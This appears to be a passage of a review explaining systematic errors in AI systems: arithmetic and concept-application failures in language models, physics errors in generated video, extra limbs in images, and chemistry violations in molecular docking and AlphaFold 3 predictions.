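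In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications to answer without written steps. Qwen3.5-2B solved 66.6% of the problems with one- or two-digit numbers, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) was still right 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This suggests that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. The Llama and Gemma models in the study did not show this pattern, so it is not a general feature of language models.

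### Training on answers alone

Several groups, including Dziri and colleagues in *Faith and Fate* (2023), reported early on that language models' arithmetic breaks down on larger problems. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers. To find out why, they trained small two-layer transformers from scratch on 80,800 such problems.

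The first model was trained only on questions and answers, with the digits written in reverse so that the carries ran in the same direction as the text. It got about 81% of digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in the middle. A 12-layer model did no better.

The researchers first trained the second model on examples that included every written step, then removed a few more steps in each round until only questions and answers remained. The model got 100% of new problems right without writing any steps. It had learned to multiply pairs of digits in its first layer, store the products at earlier positions in the text and collect them in its second layer.

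A third model never saw written steps but was also trained to predict the running total of each column, and it reached 99%. A two-layer network can therefore learn the whole procedure, and the first model failed because of how it was trained. The first model's 81% is another example of coming close to correct answers without learning the rule. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. If the products of digits are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

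### Correct definitions, wrong uses

The gap between stating a rule and using it extends beyond arithmetic. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. Their error score for judging whether an example fitted the concept was 0.55, where 1 is random guessing, so about 28% of their judgements were wrong.

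In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When the researchers asked, it answered that the words did not rhyme. The paper's title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, so a correct definition is good evidence that they understand the concept. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a good explanation is weak evidence that the model will apply the concept correctly.

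One objection is that applying a concept is harder than defining it, and that people would also make mistakes. The paper responds with examples of errors that no one who understood the concept would make, but giving people the same test would have been more convincing. The models also varied widely. In a further experiment, each model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini.

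Newer evidence suggests that the gap narrows as models improve. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested nine model configurations on "trap" versions of ordinary calculations, changed so that the usual method no longer applied. When a configuration had solved the original, it failed the trap version 36% of the time if it was the weakest of the nine and 3% if it was the strongest. The remaining failures were systematic. On the clearest trap, seven of the nine configurations gave exactly the wrong number that the researchers had predicted from the usual shortcut. In another case, a model correctly labelled a value as a layer's average, then used it as if it were a surface flow.

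### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, until the whole stack is on another peg. A short procedure solves it. The player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. With n disks this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

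*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on this and three other puzzles, checking every move with a simulator. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Accuracy did not improve when the prompt included the solution procedure, so that a model only had to follow it. The same happened with a less familiar puzzle about swapping checkers.

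Critics replied that the longest solutions might not fit within the models' output limits. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks but pointed out that length could not explain the failures on smaller ones. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) applies the same arithmetic as for illegal moves in a long chess game. At 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer has no errors only about 37% of the time. The comment also gives a reason to doubt that this sets a real limit, which is that models can notice their limitations and adapt. Shojaee and colleagues responded by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, which rules out errors from random sampling, but the model's accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine.

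That test does not rule out mistakes in the most likely token, but a constant error rate does not fit the results either. A rate high enough to cause the first mistake around move 40 would spoil about half of all solutions to the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved that puzzle almost perfectly. It also got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Its errors therefore depended on the size of the puzzle as well as the length of the answer.

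The critics were right about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. The comment and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) both point out that the crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that correctly recognised this still scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases, noting that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves. The correction does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results.

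Shojaee and colleagues take the models' failure, even with the procedure supplied, as evidence of a limited ability to follow logical steps. They also acknowledge that the solution was probably in the training data, in which case the prompt gave the models little new information. The models' difficulty was carrying out hundreds of moves correctly. The researchers did not allow tools because they wanted to test reasoning, but a user who only needs the moves can ask for a short program that prints them.

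### Written steps and calculators

Models multiply more accurately when they write out the steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. After ten solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right, but the researchers note that answering this way cannot match written reasoning. With written reasoning, current models can multiply much longer numbers. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) set 220 problems, which were products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits and sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits.

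GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers looked just like its correct ones. They were complete, in the same form and well within the length limit. Five open-weight models each solved between 149 and 199 of the problems, and their failures were mostly due to running out of space. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 problems without written steps and only 3 with them.

Writing out steps helps only if the model gets each one right. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79. The model laid out the schoolbook method correctly and got both rows right, 558 and 4,340, but then added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898. Each step also has to be small enough for the model to do. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a model with about 10 million parameters could multiply single digits and add two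 numbers almost perfectly. It got every multi-digit multiplication wrong because the format required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. For 983 × 43, it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269.

Carrying is a common source of error in long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors occurred next to columns that added up to 9 or 10, where it carried a 1 when it shouldn't have or failed to carry one when it should. In 352 + 247, for example, a false carry out of the tens column turns 599 into 699. These errors were largely independent, so longer sums are more likely to contain one. A sum of two random 100-digit numbers has about 19 columns that add up to 9 or 10, and a model that made this error at 1% of them would get about one sum in six wrong.

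GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers, as if one had been shifted sideways. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits. A person following the schoolbook method would have no reason to do better on 60-digit numbers than on 59-digit ones.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, divides arithmetic into steps small enough that all of them can be checked. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that had solved 23 of the 220 problems, with some additional training. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and gives the model three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, any carry and the next operation, which the program writes down before it continues. Because the model receives nothing else, there are only 2,446 possible inputs. Mohsenvand tested every one and proved that a model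 that gets them all right will make no mistakes on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems.

A chatbot's written reasoning cannot be guaranteed in the same way. Mohsenvand also proves that when each step can draw on earlier ones, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem. A calculator is exact for everyday sums and much faster than Sketchpad, which takes about seven seconds for a division, but the model still has to use it properly. In the experiment by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

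## Physics errors in generated video and anatomy errors in images

Few viewers would notice a ball falling too slowly in a generated video, whereas anyone can check a multiplication with a calculator. Earth's gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second squared, so a dropped ball falls 1.23 metres in half a second. At 7.1 metres per second squared, it would fall 0.89 metres. Both balls start slowly and speed up smoothly, so a viewer who doesn't know the exact size of the scene can't tell which fall is correct.

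Most current video generators are diffusion models that remove noise from all the frames of a clip together. Their output consists of pixels, with no values for mass, speed or force. A clip also includes no statement of certainty, so sharp pictures and smooth motion reassure viewers much as a confident tone reassures readers.

### Smooth motion with the wrong gravity

*PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) distinguishes plausibility from parameter faithfulness. A clip is plausible if its motion looks physical, and faithful if the motion also has the value the user asked for. If someone asks for a ball thrown on the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 m/s², a realistic-looking throw under Earth's gravity of 9.8 m/s² is plausible but not faithful.

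To measure faithfulness, the researchers wrote simple simulations of a thrown ball, a pendulum, a bouncing ball, a weight on a spring and a block on a slope, with six adjustable parameters in all. They gave a video model the first frame and a prompt naming the conditions, such as the Moon or Jupiter, and repeated each request with at least five seeds, the numbers that fix the random noise a diffusion model starts from. A program then tracked the object and calculated the parameter from its path. For the thrown ball, it calculated gravity from the curvature of the path. If the expected kind of curve fitted the path badly, with an R² below 0.8, the clip counted as non-physical and the program took no value from it.

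On the simulator's own videos, the recovered values rose with the true ones at a slope of 1.0001, where 1 is perfect. For gravity in the range common in real footage, the slopes for three open models were −0.015 for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX-5B and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter. The gravity specified in the prompt had no detectable effect.

LTX-Video mostly left the ball hanging near its starting point, even when the prompt described extremely strong gravity. CogVideoX produced clean falls, but the seed determined their speed. With one seed, gravity was about 11.4 for every requested value from 5 to 15, varying by only 0.03. With another seed, it was about 7.1.

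The researchers had planned to test two hypotheses about how a model handles requests outside the common range. Under prior reversion, the model falls back on a single default, such as Earth's gravity, while under case clamping it stays at the nearest common value. The table compares the two predictions for the thrown ball with the results from CogVideoX, assuming that prior reversion means a complete return to 9.8 m/s².

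| Requested gravity | Prior reversion | Case clamping | CogVideoX, one seed | CogVideoX, another seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (common) | 5 | 5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 15 (common) | 15 | 15 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| 25 (uncommon) | 9.8 | 15 | about the same | about the same |

Both accounts assume that the result depends only on the request, so neither can explain why it changes with the seed. Averaging over seeds can hide this variation. For example, the average of 11.4 and 7.1 is 9.25, which is close to Earth's gravity, although neither clip matches it.

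Eight combinations of model and parameter produced enough usable clips outside the common range for a comparison, and both accounts failed in all eight. In five of them, the seed explained more than 90% of the variation. For example, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter both made balls bounce almost perfectly, regardless of how much bounce was requested.

The study tested older open models on bare scenes that look little like real footage, and 10 of its 18 combinations of model and parameter gave no usable clips. Khanbayov and Kurban cite related work by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, who used photorealistic scenes and newer generators and found that objects fell as if gravity were weaker than Earth's. Thozhiyoor's team compared the timing of two falling objects, so a mistake about the scene's size or the frame rate can't explain the result.

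### Imitating the nearest training example

Outsiders rarely know which motions a commercial generator's training videos contained, so they can't be sure whether a test scene is new to the model. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by making all the training videos themselves. Their simulator drew a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways as it fell. They trained models with 22.5 million to 310 million parameters on up to 3 million of these videos. In each test, the model received three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

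For the ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's average speed error was 0.012 on new videos within the training range. That is nearly perfect, because the measuring program alone had an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own videos. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range.

More data did not reliably help outside the training range. A mid-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Yet the rule that a ball keeps its speed when nothing disturbs it is among the simplest in physics.

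The models were much better at filling gaps inside the range of their training data. The project's website, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes collision experiments in which the training data left out whole blocks of speed combinations. The models predicted the missing collisions well as long as the training data surrounded the block, even a large one, but errors grew sharply beyond the outer edge of the data.

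Kang and colleagues then examined how the models failed. They trained one on videos of fast balls moving right, plus mirrored copies moving left, and tested it on slow balls. Some slow balls moving right reversed direction. A model trained without the mirrored copies never produced this error, although it made slow balls too fast. The researchers concluded that the model was imitating similar training cases instead of applying a rule.

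In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When a test began with a blue ball, the model turned it into a square right after the frames it was given. When the blue balls in training were fast and the red ones slow, a slow blue ball stayed blue and sped up. From such pairings, Kang and colleagues found that the models kept colour most reliably, then size, then speed, then shape.

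The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The team built scenes in which objects fell and collided. Each scene used four of eight object types, which allows 70 combinations. They tested the models on ten combinations absent from training. People judged 67% of the test videos physically wrong when the training data had 6 combinations, 18% when it had 30, and 10% when it had 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations, the figure was 24%.

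These experiments and *PHYSWEEP* conflict less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues showed the model the ball already moving, and they knew every training example. Khanbayov and Kurban described the conditions in words to models trained on real footage, where the nearest training case is unknown. Those models may well imitate training examples too, but their outputs did not simply stay at the nearest common value.

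### Current scores and how far judges agree

Newer tests use realistic scenes, so someone has to judge whether each video obeys physics. In *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026), eight models each generated 250 videos from a first frame and a prompt, and 459 people rated the results from 1 to 5 on general qualities and on physical laws such as gravity and reflection. Wan2.2-27B and Google's Veo 3.1 shared the highest overall score, 3.28. Across all the models, solid objects averaged 2.79, liquids 3.08, and light and shadow 3.24.

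When two people compared the same pair of videos, they agreed on which was better overall 73% of the time, excluding ties. Chance would give 50%, so one person's judgment of one pair is weak evidence. The ranking of models was much more stable. Lin and colleagues repeatedly split the raters in half, and the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93.

AI judges cost less than human raters but are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the videos 14.5% higher than people did on average, and 34.3% higher when it had to write out its reasoning first. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated them 6.3% lower. In one clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, people gave the reflection 4.7 out of 5, but Gemini gave it 1, with a long explanation of why it was supposedly impossible. A small judge trained on the human ratings was off by only 1.1%, though Lin and colleagues tested it on videos from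 a single generator.

An AI judge can be right on average and still be wrong about the physics of individual clips. Khanbayov and Kurban had an older AI judge rate 630 of their clips, and its ratings were almost unrelated to how well a physical curve fitted the motion. It gave 5 out of 5 to a clip that dissolved into texture noise and 1 out of 5 to a clean fall. *PhysLoop* (2026) points out that automatic judges often receive only a few frames of a video and can miss errors that develop over time, which is one likely cause of the mismatch.

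Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, compares generated video with a recording of the real event, so it needs no judge. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers filmed each scene twice, and that a generated video scores 100 if it matches the first recording as well as the second one does. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that the model Cosmos3-Super scores 43.8 when it starts from one image and 59.7 when it starts from three seconds of video, which already shows how things are moving.

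A generated video's similarity to a recording is an imperfect measure of its physics. Part of the score is the squared difference between pixels, which on average equals the error of the model's average video plus the variation between its videos. A model can therefore score higher by producing less varied videos, even if their physics is no better. *What One Sample Cannot See* examines whether this effect explains why videos made with fewer denoising steps can score higher. It also notes that for 14 of the 66 scenes filmed from the centre, the two recordings are identical files.

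Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measure the motion itself. If someone throws a ball at 45 degrees and it lands at the height it left, then

maximum height = v² / 4g and distance = v² / g

where v is the launch speed and g is gravity. The height must be a quarter of the distance, whatever the speed, the gravity or the scale of the picture. Software tracks the ball and checks the ratio. The benchmark has 40 tasks of this kind, including pendulums, melting ice and magnets. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100.

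That figure is a weighted score, not the percentage of videos that obeyed the law. An AI judge's rating of the video's consistency counts for 15% and the physical measurements for 85%, so a video rated 90 for consistency and 50 for physics would score 56. The ratio test also can't detect the kind of error that Khanbayov and Kurban found. A ball thrown at 45 degrees under the wrong gravity still rises to a quarter of the horizontal distance it covers, so it would pass.

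*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tracking and geometry software for most of its physical measurements and an AI judge for properties such as melting. The table gives some of its scores out of 100 for videos generated from text alone.

| Model | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Movement and persistence of objects | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
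| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

Chen and colleagues set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a mechanics score of 30 and a prompt-following score of 92 are not on the same scale. Comparing models within a column is safer. From the bottom row to the top, the prompt-following score rises by 37 points and the mechanics score by 11. Wan2.2 follows prompts better than its predecessor, Wan2.1, but scores lower on mechanics. Knowing that a model follows prompts well therefore gives a user little information about whether its collisions conserve momentum.

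### Extra limbs from small patches

Still images can break rules of anatomy. Image generators became known for drawing hands with six fingers instead of the normal five. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute such errors to the same mechanism that lets the models produce new images.

A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Real models produce new ones, so they must fall short of the objective in some systematic way. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from a small window around it and treat every position alike. They worked out that, in the best possible network of this kind, each small patch of the noisy image moves towards the training patch it most resembles, wherever in the training images that patch came from. The finished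 picture is a mosaic of training patches that fit their surroundings.

Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white, and a window three pixels wide and three high. In a finished picture, each pixel must have the majority colour of its own window. Suppose every row of a picture reads as follows, with B for black and W for white, and the right edge joined to the left:

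B B W W B B W W B B W W

The window around any black pixel contains two black columns and one white one, so six of its nine pixels are black. White pixels pass in the same way. The picture satisfies the condition everywhere, yet it breaks the rule that a picture has a single colour, which both training images follow. A picture with one or two such stripes would also pass, because no window is large enough to show how many stripes there are.

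Image models can generate the wrong number of trouser legs or sleeves for the same reason. Kamb and Ganguli measured the windows in trained networks and found that they shrink as the image takes shape, to less than about five pixels across in the last stage. Part of the picture can then become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere. Networks trained on small pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves.

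The theory also predicts the individual picture a network will produce from given starting noise. For the best network on each of three datasets, the median r² between the predicted and actual pictures was 0.90 to 0.94. The predicted pictures also had some of the same extra limbs.

Most current image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. For one small network with attention, the theory's predictions still had a median r² of about 0.75, compared with 0.47 for predictions that assume the network copies training images. Attention often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. The theory's fit suggests that small windows still matter in such networks, but it doesn't show that they cause the extra fingers in today's much larger generators.

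### Blends of separate training examples

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) identify a different mechanism in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. Training examples often fall into separate groups, called modes, with nothing in between. Diffusion models sometimes produce outputs that fall between two modes.

Their simplest experiment uses single numbers instead of images, clustered around 1, 2 and 3. To see why a model might output 1.5, consider only the clusters at 1 and 2, and suppose every training number is exactly one or the other. When some noise remains, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best estimate of the original number is

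estimate = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 1.5) / 0.01))

where x is the noisy number. At x = 1.48 the estimate is 1.12, and at x = 1.52 it is 1.88. The right answer changes abruptly around 1.5, and the jump gets steeper as the noise decreases.

Neural networks tend to learn smoother functions than this. Suppose the network's estimate instead climbs steadily from 1 to 2 as x goes from 1.25 to 1.75. At 1.52 it estimates 1.54. The program then moves the number slightly towards 1.54 when it should have moved it most of the way to 2. If few steps remain, the output ends up near 1.5, a value that no training example had. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that this smoothness contributes to such errors.

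When an image model blends its training images, it can add an extra object. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on simple images in which each of three shapes appeared at most once, and about 5% of its outputs contained combinations that could not occur in the training images. A model trained on photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. Two hands in slightly different positions have their fingers in different places, so a blend of the two can include fingers from both.

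During the last steps of generation, the model's estimate of the finished picture kept changing for impossible outputs but settled for normal ones. In the study's artificial datasets, rejecting outputs whose estimates varied too much removed over 95% of the impossible ones and kept 96% of the rest. Someone who receives only the finished output can't see this warning sign, just as they can't see a language model's token probabilities.

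It is harder to say how common these errors are in 2026 image models. *How does My Model Fail?* (Tang, Sinha and Liu, 2025) found distorted bodies and malformed text in pictures from eight generators, including DALL-E 3 and FLUX. People marked 2,522 of 3,410 generated pictures (74%) as containing physical errors. But the team collected those pictures to train an error detector, so the percentage doesn't show how often users see such errors, and the generators are older than the current ones. The known mechanisms explain why extra fingers occur, but not how often current models produce them.

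### Whether scale will fix these errors

When OpenAI introduced its video model Sora in 2024, it described scaling up video generation as a promising path to general simulators of the physical world. Generated videos have improved since then. *Towards World Simulator* (2024) found that no model it tested could show a glass ball sinking in water, and the model Kling made an egg bounce off a rock like a rubber ball. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) described clips from Veo 3 in which a basketball bounced down a staircase in keeping with gravity and momentum.

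Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones from the same family in the ratings Lin and colleagues collected. Wan2.2 scored 3.28 with 27 billion parameters and 2.63 with 5 billion. Nvidia's Cosmos scored 2.91 with 14 billion parameters and 2.58 with 2 billion.

These ratings may overstate the models' grasp of physics, because the prompts describe the outcome. For example, a prompt about a ball rolling across a table also says that it falls off the edge. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises this problem in general. If the prompt mentions a falling apple, the fall in the video may come from the text rather than any representation of gravity.

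Models do worse when one event sets the conditions for the next. *Apple-π* (2026) tested scenes governed by a single law and scenes in which the outcome under one law becomes the starting point for another, as when a falling object hits something. Scores were generally lower for the combined scenes, and lower for real scenes than for simulated ones. *VGI-Bench* (2026) found that generated videos can also break physical laws when the prompt sets a goal. In one video a laptop tilts, but the cup on its lid stays where it is.

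Those who expect scale to work can point to Kang and colleagues' results on new combinations, where broader training cut abnormal videos from 67% to 10%. Sceptics can point to the same study's results on speeds outside the training range, where neither more data nor larger models helped. For a generator trained on vast amounts of real footage, most everyday requests probably resemble new combinations of familiar things, but requests such as a ball thrown under Jupiter's gravity do not.

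The simulated tests can't settle the question for frontier models, which are far larger than the 310-million-parameter network and learn from far more varied videos. The results from *PVBench* suggest that the latest models still have trouble with ordinary mechanics, but they don't show whether more scaling would help. The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves open whether a model can learn physics from video alone or also needs to interact with the world or have physical knowledge built in.

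Building some structure into the model has helped in small tests. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a model that represents objects in three dimensions instead of as flat pictures. When the researchers removed the ground, which the model had not seen in training, the objects kept moving in a physically consistent way. A Cosmos model fine-tuned for comparison often left them hanging in the air.

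Developers can also generate several videos and keep the one that a second model scores highest. This raised Cosmos3-Super's Physics-IQ score from 43.8 to 48.9 when it started from an image, and from 59.7 to 63.4 when it started from video. In *SPAR* (2026), people rated videos selected in a similar way 4.08 out of 5 on average for physical plausibility, though on only 15 scenes.

Selecting from several generated videos works only if at least one is right and the check measures the right thing. If a user asked CogVideoX for a gravity of 7, a program that measured the falls in videos from several seeds could pick the one at 7.1. A judge that rated plausibility might as easily pick the one at 11.4.

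## Molecular structures that violate chemistry

A generated molecule is easier to check than a generated video, where a program first has to find the moving object in the pixels. The model outputs the molecule as a list of atoms and their positions, and chemists know many of the rules those positions must follow.

Chemists measure these distances in ångströms (Å), each a ten-billionth of a metre. Two carbon atoms joined by a single bond lie about 1.54 Å apart, and this length varies little between molecules. Atoms that are not bonded to each other repel strongly at close range, so two unbonded carbon atoms normally stay at least about 3.4 Å apart, and they clash if they come much closer. A less familiar rule concerns chirality, or handedness. A carbon atom bonded to four different groups can hold them in two arrangements that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Both forms have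 the same atoms and bonds, but a protein may bind one and not the other.

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand, its position and shape in the pocket a pose, and the protein and ligand together a complex. Experiments can determine the true pose, but they are slow, so researchers try to predict it. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation:

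RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here n is the number of atoms in the ligand and d₁ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of the first atom. By convention, a pose counts as correct if its RMSD is within 2 Å. But averaging can hide a large error. If 24 of a ligand's 25 atoms are exactly right and the last is 5 Å out of place, the RMSD is only 1 Å, although the bond to that atom is more than twice its normal length.

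### PoseBusters and the first neural docking methods

Docking predicts a ligand's pose in a known protein structure. Classical docking programs such as AutoDock Vina and Gold bend the ligand only at bonds that can rotate, and their scoring formulas penalise clashes. Around 2022, several groups published neural networks trained on known complexes to do docking. The groups reported better results than the classical programs but measured only RMSD.

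Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, tested five of these networks with software that checks whether a pose is physically possible. It rejects a pose if, for example:

- a bond is more than 25% outside the expected range of lengths
- an atom in a flat ring lies more than 0.25 Å from the plane of the ring
- a ligand atom and a protein atom are closer than 75% of their normal minimum distance (about 2.6 Å for two carbons)
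- the ligand has the wrong handedness.

The limits are loose enough that almost all the experimental structures in the study pass. The table gives results on 85 well-known complexes, many of which were in the networks' training data.

| Method | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | neural | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | neural | 59% | 5.9% |
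| AutoDock Vina | classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | neural | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first on RMSD alone but third once the software rejected invalid poses. Of the other networks, TankBind often got the handedness wrong, Uni-Mol often got the bond lengths wrong, and EquiBind tended to push the ligand into the protein.

On 308 newer complexes that none of the networks had trained on, 58% of Vina's poses and 55% of Gold's were both valid and within 2 Å, compared with 12% for DiffDock, the best of the networks. Buttenschoen and colleagues could repair many of the invalid poses with a force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. They moved the ligand's atoms until its energy stopped falling. One Uni-Mol pose became valid, and its error fell from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. DiffDock still trailed the classical programs after this repair.

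Newer co-folding models, which predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together instead of starting from a known protein structure, have since reversed this ranking on the same benchmark. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) cite success rates by RMSD of about 81% for AlphaFold 3 and 38% for DiffDock. When the programs also received the location of the pocket, AlphaFold 3 reached 93% and Vina about 60%.

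That benchmark has become too easy for such models. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each test complex is to its closest match in the training data, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the overlap of the pockets and of the ligands' poses. 87% of the PoseBusters complexes scored above 50. The paper's own benchmark, Runs N' Poses, has 2,600 complexes released after September 2021 and reports results separately for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Across four co-folding models, 23.4% of predictions had a ligand atom too close to the protein and 16% had the wrong handedness, so the newer models still broke rules that PoseBusters checks.

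### Errors in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 places atoms by diffusion, the same kind of process that some image generators use when they produce people with extra fingers. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, needed carefully tuned training penalties to keep its structures chemically plausible. According to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, the new model doesn't need them, because it learns local detail by learning to remove small amounts of noise. As a result, its local structure looks sharp even where the network is uncertain about the atoms' positions, just as a chatbot's sentences are fluent whether or not they are accurate.

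The developers report that 4.4% of predictions in the PoseBusters benchmark had a chirality error, even though the model receives a reference structure with the correct handedness as input. In one case, it produced the alpha form of a sugar acid instead of the beta form, which differs at a single carbon atom.

The model also sometimes makes atoms overlap. In the most extreme cases, entire chains overlapped in complexes made of several copies of the same protein. Penalizing overlaps when choosing among several predictions made these errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Nearly all the remaining errors occurred in complexes of protein with DNA or RNA that had more than 2,000 amino acids and more than 100 nucleotides.

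The third error is invented structure. Some stretches of a protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 2 usually drew them as long, loose ribbons that biologists had learned to recognise. A diffusion model tends to give them a compact, plausible structure instead, which AlphaFold 3's developers call hallucination. They greatly reduced it by training AlphaFold 3 to produce ribbons too, using predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model as additional training data.

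### Which errors the confidence scores detect

AlphaFold 3 reports its certainty through a separate part of the network. During training, the program generates a complete structure in a few large steps and measures how it differs from the experimental one. The confidence part learns to predict those differences. It produces several scores:

- pLDDT, from 0 to 100, estimates how accurately the model has placed each atom relative to its surroundings. Scores above 70 generally count as confident and scores above 90 as very confident.
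- Predicted aligned error estimates how far one part of the structure would be out of place if another part were lined up with the truth.
- ipTM, from 0 to 1, summarises how well two molecules fit together, such as a protein and its ligand.

These scores work well for detecting invented structure, which typically gets very low confidence. Colouring the structure by pLDDT usually reveals invented parts that may look convincing from their shape alone.

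Confidence scores are less suited to detecting errors in chirality. pLDDT estimates errors in distances, and a molecule has the same internal distances as its mirror image. Reversing the handedness of a single carbon atom changes some distances to the protein, but often only slightly. For the benchmark, the developers therefore checked handedness and clashes directly. They divided a prediction's ranking score by 100 if it failed either check, but the wrong sugar still ranked first.

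The evidence is mixed on whether ipTM identifies ligands placed in the wrong position. The developers found that ligand poses with higher ipTM were more often correct. Škrinjar and colleagues tested how well an ipTM cut-off separated correct from incorrect poses when half were correct, so guessing would score 50%. The cut-off classified 70–90% of poses correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for AlphaFold 3 and two other models. The best cut-off ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, so a score of 0.9 does not indicate the same reliability in every model.

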